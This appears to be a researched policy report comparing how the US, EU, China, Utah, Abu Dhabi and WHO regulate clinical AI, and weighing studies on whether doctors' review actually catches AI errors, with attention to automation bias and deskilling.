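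The National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Companies have an incentive to decide that only one is. A doctor might reasonably choose something other than metformin for a diabetic patient with heart or kidney disease, so it is debatable whether a program that proposed only metformin would qualify.

The agency also deleted a passage on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. The passage had treated this risk and the software's level of automation as relevant to whether a product really supports a professional. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the deletion widens the range of software that professionals can use without it counting as a device.

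Urgent decisions are still a problem for software makers. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved its concern about urgency from the third condition to the fourth, because a doctor who must act at once may have no time to review the software's reasons. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can benefit from the new leniency, but one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA has not explained where between the two a decision becomes urgent.

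The fourth condition is the closest to a test of whether software supports or replaces a doctor. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the agency recommended that products include a plain-language explanation of their data and methods, their test results, and any missing patient information. But the condition concerns what the maker intends the product to make possible, so the software's legal status stays the same even if a doctor never reads the reasons it shows. A regulator can inspect an explanation screen before the product goes on sale, but it cannot watch every doctor use the product.

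### Europe's device classes and human oversight

European law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Software that helps diagnose or treat an individual patient is generally a medical device. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, the second lowest of four, unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if a decision could seriously damage a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Under official guidance from 2019, the class also depends on the software's role, so a program that makes a diagnosis may be in a higher class than one that only informs a doctor about the same disease.

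Ong and colleagues found ten eye products in the lowest class. A strict reading might put retinal grading programs in the top class, because untreated retinopathy can cause permanent blindness. But older rules put much software in the lowest class, and transitional arrangements let some of those products stay on sale.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of human oversight for AI devices that need approval from an outside certifier, which generally means class IIa and above. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, recognise malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

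This does not mean that a person has to look at each result. In the same article of the Act, lawmakers explicitly required human checks for systems that identify people remotely by their faces. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The Act contains no such requirement for medical devices. In 2022, before the Act passed, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports by itself on chest X-rays without abnormalities and leaves the others to radiologists.

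The oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. In December it proposed a broader revision of the device rules that would stop most of the Act's requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

Data-protection law comes closer to limiting replacement. Europeans have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might argue the same about a treatment recommendation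 that the doctor almost always accepts, though it is uncertain whether courts would extend the ruling to medicine.

Approval as a medical device does not let a product issue prescriptions either. EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and lets member states decide who qualifies. German doctors' representatives can therefore say both that no rule prohibits AI in a practice and that a doctor must decide on every repeat prescription.

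### China's test of review and signature

Chinese rules put most weight on who made the decision. They require a licensed doctor's review and signature however accurate the software is.

Inspectors can apply this test fairly easily by checking whether the named doctor exists, holds the right licence, and signed before the pharmacy dispensed the medicine. It is much harder for them to find out whether the doctor thought about the patient, because careful and careless doctors currently leave much the same record. The commentators who want a law specifying how doctors should check AI results have therefore identified a real gap.

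### Utah's three classes

Utah's draft is meant to fill this gap. The state's AI office, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, published it on 24 November 2026 for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office says it is "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's main provisions, which sort clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides.

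| Class | What the system does | How it might work for the van driver |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | Suggests metformin and waits for the doctor |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Renews metformin if a recent kidney test was normal, and a doctor looks at the case later |
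| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Tells the driver that there is no referable retinopathy, with no doctor involved |

Under the draft, clinics could use assistive systems in ordinary care. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the kind of temporary state contract that covers Doctronic's renewals. These agreements can reduce penalties and give a company time to correct violations, and they require regular audits. The draft would bar them from waiving malpractice liability.

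Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and to have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not count:

- **Checking a sample.** If a doctor reads one all-clear letter in ten, the other nine patients get no protection from that reading.
- **Checking afterwards.** The driver may already have taken the tablets, or decided not to see a specialist.
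- **Checking only that the system ran or that a form is complete.** A complete form can contain the wrong drug.
- **Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.** A doctor who is at lunch would approve everything.
- **Rushed or poorly informed review.** A clinician may have "too little time", too heavy a workload or too few facts to judge each result.

An inspector could detect the first four from a clinic's written procedures. The fifth is more ambitious because it depends on the doctor's working conditions. A clinic could follow its procedures and still fail if it gave one doctor several hundred results to approve in a morning. But "too little time" has no obvious cut-off. An ophthalmologist might need only seconds to judge a clear photograph of a healthy retina, while a pharmacist might need ten minutes for a patient who takes twelve drugs.

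The fourth exclusion conflicts with the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a members' draft posted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. The proposal would recognise AI services as a type of healthcare provider. Its "supervised autonomous" systems would act while a clinician could intervene, an arrangement that Utah's draft does not count as review.

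### Problems with the Utah draft

The three classes overlap. A doctor who approves a prescription by clicking without thinking has made something like an "affirmative decision", which suggests the system is assistive. But if that click doesn't count as meaningful review, the system has also prescribed without meaningful review, which makes it integrated autonomous. The system would be allowed everywhere in Utah under the first reading, but only in pilots under the second. Lawmakers could fix this by stating that an affirmative decision requires a meaningful review.

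With this fix, a system's class would depend partly on how busy the clinic was, so the same product could be assistive in a quiet practice and autonomous in an overworked one. The company selling it could not know the class in advance, which is inconvenient for the company. But the classification would probably be accurate, because whether a doctor has been replaced depends on what the doctor does.

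The draft may also restrict systems that already work well. Automated insulin pumps come close to the description of a directive system, because they change doses within settings a prescriber has approved, before any clinician reviews the change. The FDA has also authorised autonomous retinal systems that diagnose or screen without a doctor's review. Read literally, the draft would require a temporary agreement for both if its definition of AI covers them. Legislators would presumably want to exempt products with a long safety record, and manufacturers and patients can ask for an exemption during the comment period.

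Hospitals would have new duties for all three classes. They would have to record each tool's version and class, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. They would also have to record who is told about a failure and who is legally responsible. They could not make using the tool a condition of employment, which might help a doctor who wants to ignore it.

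In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its broader aim is to place responsibility "where the real decision was made" and not on whoever is easiest to name. A definition of review helps with this, because a doctor who had no realistic chance to reject an output did not really make the decision.

Federal policy is moving the other way. From 28 December 2026, certified health-record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain this information before using a tool. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

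### Abu Dhabi's "AI clinicians"

Abu Dhabi's Department of Health has accepted that some AI systems may perform clinical work, and is creating a way to authorise them. Its "AI Clinician Framework", published in October 2026, sets rules for the research, authorisation and oversight of systems that perform "clinical activities", and keeps physicians accountable (Emirates 24|7, *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research*, 2026). Yesil's *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (2026) adds that systems must have a route for referring patients, so that complex cases go to a doctor immediately.

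In China, software cannot be a clinician because it is not on the register, and American doctors are lobbying to keep the same true in the United States. Abu Dhabi, however, now has an official category for AI that does a clinician's tasks, although the emphasis on research suggests the department does not yet regard such systems as part of ordinary care.

The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025), published a year before the framework, sounds stricter. It requires AI to operate under human oversight at all times, and says that clinicians "should retain ultimate decision-making authority" whenever AI assists them. It applies to every licensed healthcare organisation in the emirate. Organisations must tell patients when AI contributes to a decision and, where applicable, that they may opt out.

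But the standard allows either a "human in the loop", who normally approves each output before it takes effect, or a "human on the loop", who watches the system act and can intervene. The second form would let software send routine results by itself, provided someone monitored the service. Both governments could truthfully say that they require human oversight, but Utah's draft would not count the second form as meaningful review, because the output goes ahead unless someone stops it.

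### Tuberculosis screening without human readers

The World Health Organization (WHO) has explicitly accepted replacement for one task. Its 2021 recommendation allows tuberculosis programmes to use software "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. This covers both screening and triage, in which a clinic uses the X-ray to decide which people with symptoms need a tuberculosis test.

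The software gives each X-ray a score for signs of the disease. Before any treatment, people who score above a threshold chosen by the programme provide sputum for a laboratory test, preferably a rapid one that detects the bacterium's DNA. A healthy-looking person with a low score normally goes home without anyone having to look at the X-ray.

WHO's minimum targets for a tuberculosis triage test are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Suppose a program that exactly meets them screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

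| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No tuberculosis | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,060 | 6,940 | 10,000 |

Only about 3% of the flagged people are ill, so the flag would be useless as a diagnosis, but it works well for deciding who gets a laboratory test. The programme needs 3,060 tests instead of 10,000 and still finds up to 90 of the 100 cases, depending on how many the laboratory test misses.

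WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The evaluations behind it covered three commercial software products, whose accuracy was in a similar range to that of human readers. Accuracy varied from place to place, so WHO advises programmes to set the threshold using local data.

Unlike the other tests, this approach compares software with human readers. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, and patients there may wait days for a reading or never get one. WHO considered whether software could do the task about as well as the people available, and did not require that a person be able to check each result. However, a program built only for tuberculosis may miss a tumour or an enlarged heart that a human reader might notice.

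WHO's recommendation is advice to health programmes and does not override national law. A country that requires a doctor to sign every X-ray report would have to change that rule, or exempt screening from it, before it could follow the recommendation in full.

### Chatbots that simulate practice

No doctor reviews the answers a chatbot gives the public, so tests based on a doctor's review work poorly for it. The American exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to medical software for patients and caregivers, but Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not otherwise cover consumer tools.

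Whether a chatbot is a device therefore depends on its intended use. The agency can infer that use from the company's advertising and the product's design, so a disclaimer does not settle the question. A company that sells a chatbot to adjust diabetes medicines would probably be selling a device. It is much less clear whether a general assistant is a device if it answers a question about metformin among many unrelated requests. European device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose and has the same difficulty.

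The content of the answer matters too. Anyone can read in a leaflet that adults often start on 500 milligrams once or twice a day, but "Take 1,000 milligrams tonight" is an instruction to a particular person, and the right dose depends on that person's kidneys and other medicines. Chatbots easily move from general information to personal instructions because users describe their own symptoms and ask what they should do.

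Some American states regulate how chatbots present themselves. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or wording that implies a licensed professional is providing the care. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the law also protects users' data and restricts targeted advertising. Rules on titles and disclosure are worthwhile because they prevent deception, and people may trust a "doctor" more than a program. They do not make the advice any safer, because a chatbot that discloses it is software can still recommend the wrong dose.

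Other states restrict the task itself. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a Maine law of April 2026 lets licensed mental-health professionals use AI for administration and some supplementary work, but not to make treatment decisions or communicate therapeutically with patients. Nor may they let it deal with patients independently. Under a rule that bound only professionals, patients could still download a chatbot that their therapist could not offer them. India's ban avoids this gap by applying to the AI platforms.

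### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to five cases. Abu Dhabi's column combines the 2025 standard with the announced aims of the new framework, so its entries are the least certain.

| Case | United States (FDA) | European Union | China | Utah's draft | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts a prescription and a doctor approves it with one click | Probably unregulated support if it shows its reasons and offers any suitable alternatives | Allowed if the software has device approval | Allowed on the usual reading | Depends on whether the doctor really reviewed it | Allowed, as the clinician decides |
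| Software sends a normal screening result that nobody has read | Allowed with FDA authorisation for that use | Allowed with certification | Not allowed | Pilot only | Probably needs authorisation |
| Software renews a medicine under a standing protocol | Outside the exemption; arguably a device | Not allowed where a professional must decide, as in Germany | Not allowed | Pilot only | Probably needs authorisation |
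| A chatbot names a dose to a consumer | A device if the maker intends it for treatment | A device if the maker intends it for treatment | Not a valid prescription; may be unlicensed practice | Unclear | Unclear if the company is not a licensed provider |
| Software replaces human readers of tuberculosis X-rays | Allowed with FDA authorisation for that use | Allowed with certification | A doctor must confirm any diagnosis | Pilot only | Probably needs authorisation |

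#### The one-click prescription

Suppose a doctor approves 240 draft prescriptions in an hour, or one every 15 seconds. This would pass most of the tests, because the software displays its reasons, the doctor can reject each prescription, and a licensed person has signed. Only Utah's draft would make the outcome depend on whether 15 seconds was enough time.

The others understandably overlook the problem. The FDA judges the product before any doctor uses it, European certifiers do much the same, and Chinese inspectors see the signature afterwards. None of them is well placed to see what happens in the 15 seconds between the draft and the click. A hospital could find out from its computer logs, which would also show how often the doctor changed a draft. But a low rate could mean either that the doctor was not reading the drafts or that the drafts were good.

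#### The unread normal result

The United States and the EU can allow a program to decide without a doctor because their regulators approve programs based on performance across many patients. If a program misses few enough cases in a trial, the regulator can accept that it will miss some in practice. China's rule requires a doctor to decide each patient's case, even if the program has a good record. The disagreement is over whether evidence from a group of patients can replace a doctor's attention to each one.

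China's position has a practical weakness in screening, where most results are normal. At the rates in the earlier example of 10,000 people, doctors would have to sign 8,566 clear results to have a chance of catching 30 missed cases. A doctor who has just approved 200 healthy retinas may not examine the next one carefully. Utah's draft has the same weakness, since it would require a meaningful review of every all-clear outside a pilot.

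#### The renewal under a standing protocol

Doctors often write standing protocols that let a nurse or pharmacist act for any patient who meets certain conditions, for instance by giving a flu vaccine. A nurse who follows a protocol is licensed, assesses whether the patient fits it, and may notice something its author did not foresee. This weakens the argument a company could make that software following a protocol merely carries out the doctor's earlier decision. Utah's draft recognises the protocol by creating the directive class, but still does not treat a decision made in advance as a review.

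The FDA's position is uncertain in practice. Software that renews a prescription by itself makes no recommendation to a professional, so it falls outside the exemption for decision support. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. For now, the company's legal position depends partly on the FDA's choice not to intervene.

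The stricter rules allow ordinary refills because a doctor has decided on the full supply for a particular patient. If the van driver's doctor prescribes a month of metformin with eleven refills, the pharmacy can supply it for a year without anyone asking about the driver's kidneys. The rules look inconsistent because a program that asked about side effects every month would check on the driver more often, yet its renewals would be unlawful in most places.

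A clinic could have the doctor authorise a year of refills and the software question the driver before each one, alerting the doctor or pharmacist if something seemed wrong. The software could delay a refill but not extend the treatment. Under most of the tests, this would probably count as support, because every tablet would still come from a doctor's order. Delays carry risks too, particularly for drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as blood thinners, so a person would need to respond quickly to the alerts.

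#### The chatbot's dose

The tests work least well on this case, although it involves the least supervision. China's signature rule applies to prescriptions, and a dose shown on a screen does not permit a pharmacy to dispense anything. The dose can still harm a consumer who already has the medicine at home or can buy it without a prescription. Utah's draft might count the chatbot as an autonomous system that "treats", but part of the draft relies on hospital licences for enforcement, and the company behind a chatbot may not have one.

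Strict rules for clinics could make this gap matter more. If a clinic's renewal program requires a doctor's review and a general chatbot does not, patients who cannot get an appointment may turn to the chatbot, which has less information about them. This is a reason to regulate chatbots that recommend doses for individual patients at least as closely as clinic software, though it does not justify dropping the review.

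#### The tuberculosis X-ray

American and European law would treat this case much like the normal retinal result, as a device whose maker must prove that it works for the stated use. WHO's approach differs because it also considers what care is available without the program. Its reasoning is therefore much stronger for a remote district with no radiologists than for a city hospital with radiologists on duty, even though both could use the same program.

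None of the five legal tests makes that distinction directly. A tuberculosis programme in Utah would need a pilot agreement to follow WHO's advice, whether or not it had a radiologist. A Chinese county clinic would need a doctor to confirm the result, and if no doctor there could read chest X-rays, it would have to send the images to one who could. The provincial image-reading centres that China is encouraging could supply the signature within minutes if they had enough staff. Otherwise, patients would have to wait, or the doctors would have to sign results faster than they could read the X-rays.

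## Whether a doctor's review catches the system's errors

A doctor's signature protects the van driver from a wrong grade only if the doctor notices the mistake. People who write rules requiring a doctor's approval mostly take this for granted. Some researchers have tested it by giving doctors wrong advice and counting how often they followed it. Others have compared doctors who use AI with the same AI working alone. The results suggest that review often removes fewer errors than the rule-writers assume and adds some new ones, although it works well for certain tasks.

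### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, causes two kinds of mistake, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The doctor can follow bad advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission).

Doctors probably find it harder to catch what the software misses than what it wrongly marks. Zhang Peng, the hospital vice-president whom Yang interviewed, said that AI sometimes marks the cross-section of a blood vessel in the lung as a nodule. A radiologist who looks at the marked spot has a fair chance of seeing that it is a vessel. If the software overlooks a real nodule, there is no mark to draw the radiologist's attention to it.

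Automation bias arises partly because busy people tend to stop paying attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this explanation to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some users think the system's judgement is better than their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. When the software is usually right, accepting its output unchecked usually does no harm, which reinforces the habit. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as the output becomes harder to check.

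Doctors can also reject correct advice, which researchers call disuse. False alarms are a common cause. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, about four in five flags were false at the Guangxi draft's minimum accuracy. A doctor who has dismissed several false flags in a row may dismiss the next one even if it is right. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors also often distrust a diagnosis when they cannot see how the software gathered the evidence for it. Making software more persuasive should reduce disuse but is likely to increase automation bias.

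### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

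*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given AI advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the unadjusted gap of about 12 points implies a loss of about 23 points on the flawed cases. The doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore its advice, but this was not enough to protect them from the errors. The trial did not test whether doctors would do better without AI, because all of them had access to it.

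Doctors who read images can be even more suggestible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

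| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. These percentages may therefore not hold in ordinary practice.

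Other readers lost much less accuracy in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With those figures, the advice would help on average if it was right more than about 26% of the time. Students' accuracy fell twice as much as the whole group's when the AI was wrong.

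### Doctors who resisted it

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that wrong AI advice did not make experienced primary-care doctors less accurate at diagnosing skin diseases. The 153 doctors in the study each diagnosed 12 cases from photographs, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some doctors saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. Overall, AI advice raised the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points.

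People without medical training had the easier task of telling a harmless mole from a skin cancer, and they lost about 21 points when a wrong answer came with a fluent explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students also deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the doctors' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases without AI. Wrong advice therefore could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

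Review has more clearly succeeded in catching errors in medical notes. *For the record*, a review article on software that writes up consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors are relatively easy to catch because a doctor who took part in the conversation knows roughly what the note should contain, whereas a doctor who receives the van driver's grade from a distant clinic has no such knowledge to check it against.

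### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer can correct wrong outputs but can also spoil correct ones. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and changes a share *f* of the correct outputs into wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the system errs in 2% of cases, and the doctor catches half of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct outputs. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong before review. The doctor catches 100 of these but spoils 98 correct outputs, so 198 are wrong after review.

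| The system's output | Number | Effect of the doctor's review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | Corrects 100 | 100 |
| Correct | 9,800 | Spoils 98 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | Changes 198 | 198 |

The doctor reads 10,000 outputs and changes 198 of them. Of these changes, 100 correct an error (1.00% of all outputs) and 98 introduce one (0.98%), so the number of errors falls only from 200 to 198. A hospital that looked only at the 100 corrections would think the review was working well.

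The more accurate the system is, the less often a doctor can wrongly overrule it before review adds more errors than it removes. If the system errs in only 0.5% of cases and the doctor wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, review adds errors overall even if the doctor catches every one of the system's mistakes.

### Real numbers for the formula

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, provides real values for all three quantities. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer, with the textbook and guideline passages it cited in support, and could change their own answer.

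The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues also report how often the doctors and the AI disagreed, so readers can work out how the AI would have done alone.

| Doctor's final answer | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 31 | 577 | 608 |
| Wrong | 61 | 67 | 128 |
| Total | 92 | 644 | 736 |

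The AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors caught 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but gave wrong final answers in 67 of the cases it got right (about 10%). Their final answers were therefore about five percentage points less accurate than the AI's. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's correct one, an error called disuse.

The doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but their review made the AI's answers worse. For a clinic choosing between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, this result favors the doctor with AI. It weakens only the claim that a doctor's approval makes the system safer.

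The test put the doctors at a disadvantage in some ways. They could not look anything up, while the AI had a textbook, and the researchers used only questions for which the AI had found enough material. In a clinic, a doctor could also examine the patient and might know things that the system did not. That would raise the share of errors caught, though nobody can tell how much from multiple-choice questions.

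*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials, the latest by Everett and colleagues in 2026, in which doctors with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone. In Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*, 101 American doctors wrote plans for patient cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Their plans were better with AI than without it, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's, which shows that the doctors had something to contribute.

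### A test of doctors signing off AI drafts

Google researchers have tested an arrangement that resembles the Chinese rule (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). An AI system interviewed actors who played patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. It was not supposed to give patients individual advice itself. An experienced doctor could edit the draft, and had to either approve the message before it was sent or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

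According to independent doctors who rated the results, the reviewers' edits to the AI's drafts improved the diagnosis in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The edits did less damage to the treatment plans. When less experienced doctors had conducted the interviews and written the drafts, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios. A likely reason for the difference is that the AI's diagnoses were better to begin with and left less to correct. Prejudice against AI does not explain it, because the reviewers did not know whether a person or the AI had written a draft.

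This was a simulation by a company that develops such systems, and the reviewers were new to the arrangement. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that supervision designed for junior colleagues will work equally well for software. Senior doctors can improve a junior's work because they usually know more, but they may not know more than the system about the diagnosis, even if they know more about the patient.

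### Errors that matter more than others

The formula counts every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Multiplying each side by the average harm of the errors on that side corrects this. The next table uses the earlier figures, with an error rate of 2%, and sets the harm of one error added by the doctor to 1.

| Harm of an error that the doctor removes | Harm removed per 100 outputs | Harm added per 100 outputs |
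|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ten times as great | 10.00 | 0.98 |
| One-tenth as great | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Review is clearly worthwhile in the second row, which might describe a doctor who stops dangerous prescriptions and occasionally delays a harmless one. It is clearly harmful in the third, which might describe a doctor who tidies up wording but sometimes deletes a drug the patient needs.

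In retinal screening, the value of a doctor's review can depend on how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral. In the example of 10,000 people, the program cleared 8,566, of whom 30 had the disease. A doctor who reread all the cleared photographs might find 15 of the 30 and needlessly refer 1% of the healthy people, or 85 patients. The review would then remove 15 errors and add 85, but it would still be worthwhile if a missed case is at least six times as bad as a needless referral. Most patients would probably agree that it is.

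Weighting errors by harm can also make a doctor's review look less effective, if doctors are worst at catching the most harmful errors. Wu and colleagues asked specialists to rate how much harm each mistake in a treatment plan could do. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A doctor may not notice that one item is missing from an otherwise sensible plan.

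### Seventy-two seconds

A doctor also needs time to review each output. One who approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. That may be plenty for a clear retinal photograph but too little for a complicated prescription.

The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, about ten times as long, and the planted errors still affected their diagnoses. *For the record* reports that editing an AI-drafted note took an average of four and a half minutes in a simulation. At that speed, a doctor could check about 106 notes in eight hours if they did nothing else. In Google's test, reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving is useful, but a doctor could supervise fewer than twice as many patients as they could see on their own.

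Reviewing the 8,566 cleared photographs at 72 seconds each would take a doctor 171 hours, or about 21 working days. If the doctor found 15 missed cases, that would be more than 11 hours per case. In the same time, the doctor could have spent seven minutes with each of the 1,434 people the program flagged, who are much more likely to be ill.

Chinese hospitals already use AI to read images on a scale where such sums matter. A system that Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai introduced in May 2026 to look for several diseases in one chest scan has handled more than 2.5 million cases, according to Guangming Daily's *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* (2026). A radiologist there said it had cut reading time by 33%. Faster reading is good for patients as long as doctors catch as many errors as before, but reading time doesn't measure that.

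### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A reviewer must be good enough at the task to recognise a mistake, but may get worse at it after relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others.

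*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using an AI system. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In a similar period afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before the system arrived.

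The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. It compared two periods without a control group of centres that had never used AI, and the patients differed somewhat between the periods. Poland had also suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took on more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods.

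Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. If they are right, the decline comes from a habit of attention and may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss in its search, and there is some evidence against it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". The question is still open, and it is important for rules that make doctors the final check on the software. An eye doctor who only confirms grades and never assigns one unaided may gradually become worse at catching the software's errors. Clinics could guard against this by having doctors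 grade some photographs with the AI off, which would also show whether their accuracy was slipping.

### Judging before seeing the output

One way to improve review is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the software's. The eye doctor would grade the driver's photograph first, then compare the two grades and look again if they differed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which answering first reduced over-reliance. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to see the AI's suggestion first or to answer first. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the same research, suggests requiring users to give a diagnosis before the software offers other possibilities.

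Doctors who judge first can still be swayed by a wrong answer from the AI. In Chanda's study, doctors judged first on every question, but they gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The software also saves little time this way, because the doctor has to do the whole task. Judging first makes most sense where mistakes are serious and cases are few, as with a certificate that could end someone's driving career.

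### The trouble with showing reasons

The American exemption for decision-support software depends on showing doctors the reasons for an output. Seeing the reasons may help doctors check the output, but it can also lead them to stop checking. In Chanda's study, when doctors thought that a cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the difference is very large.

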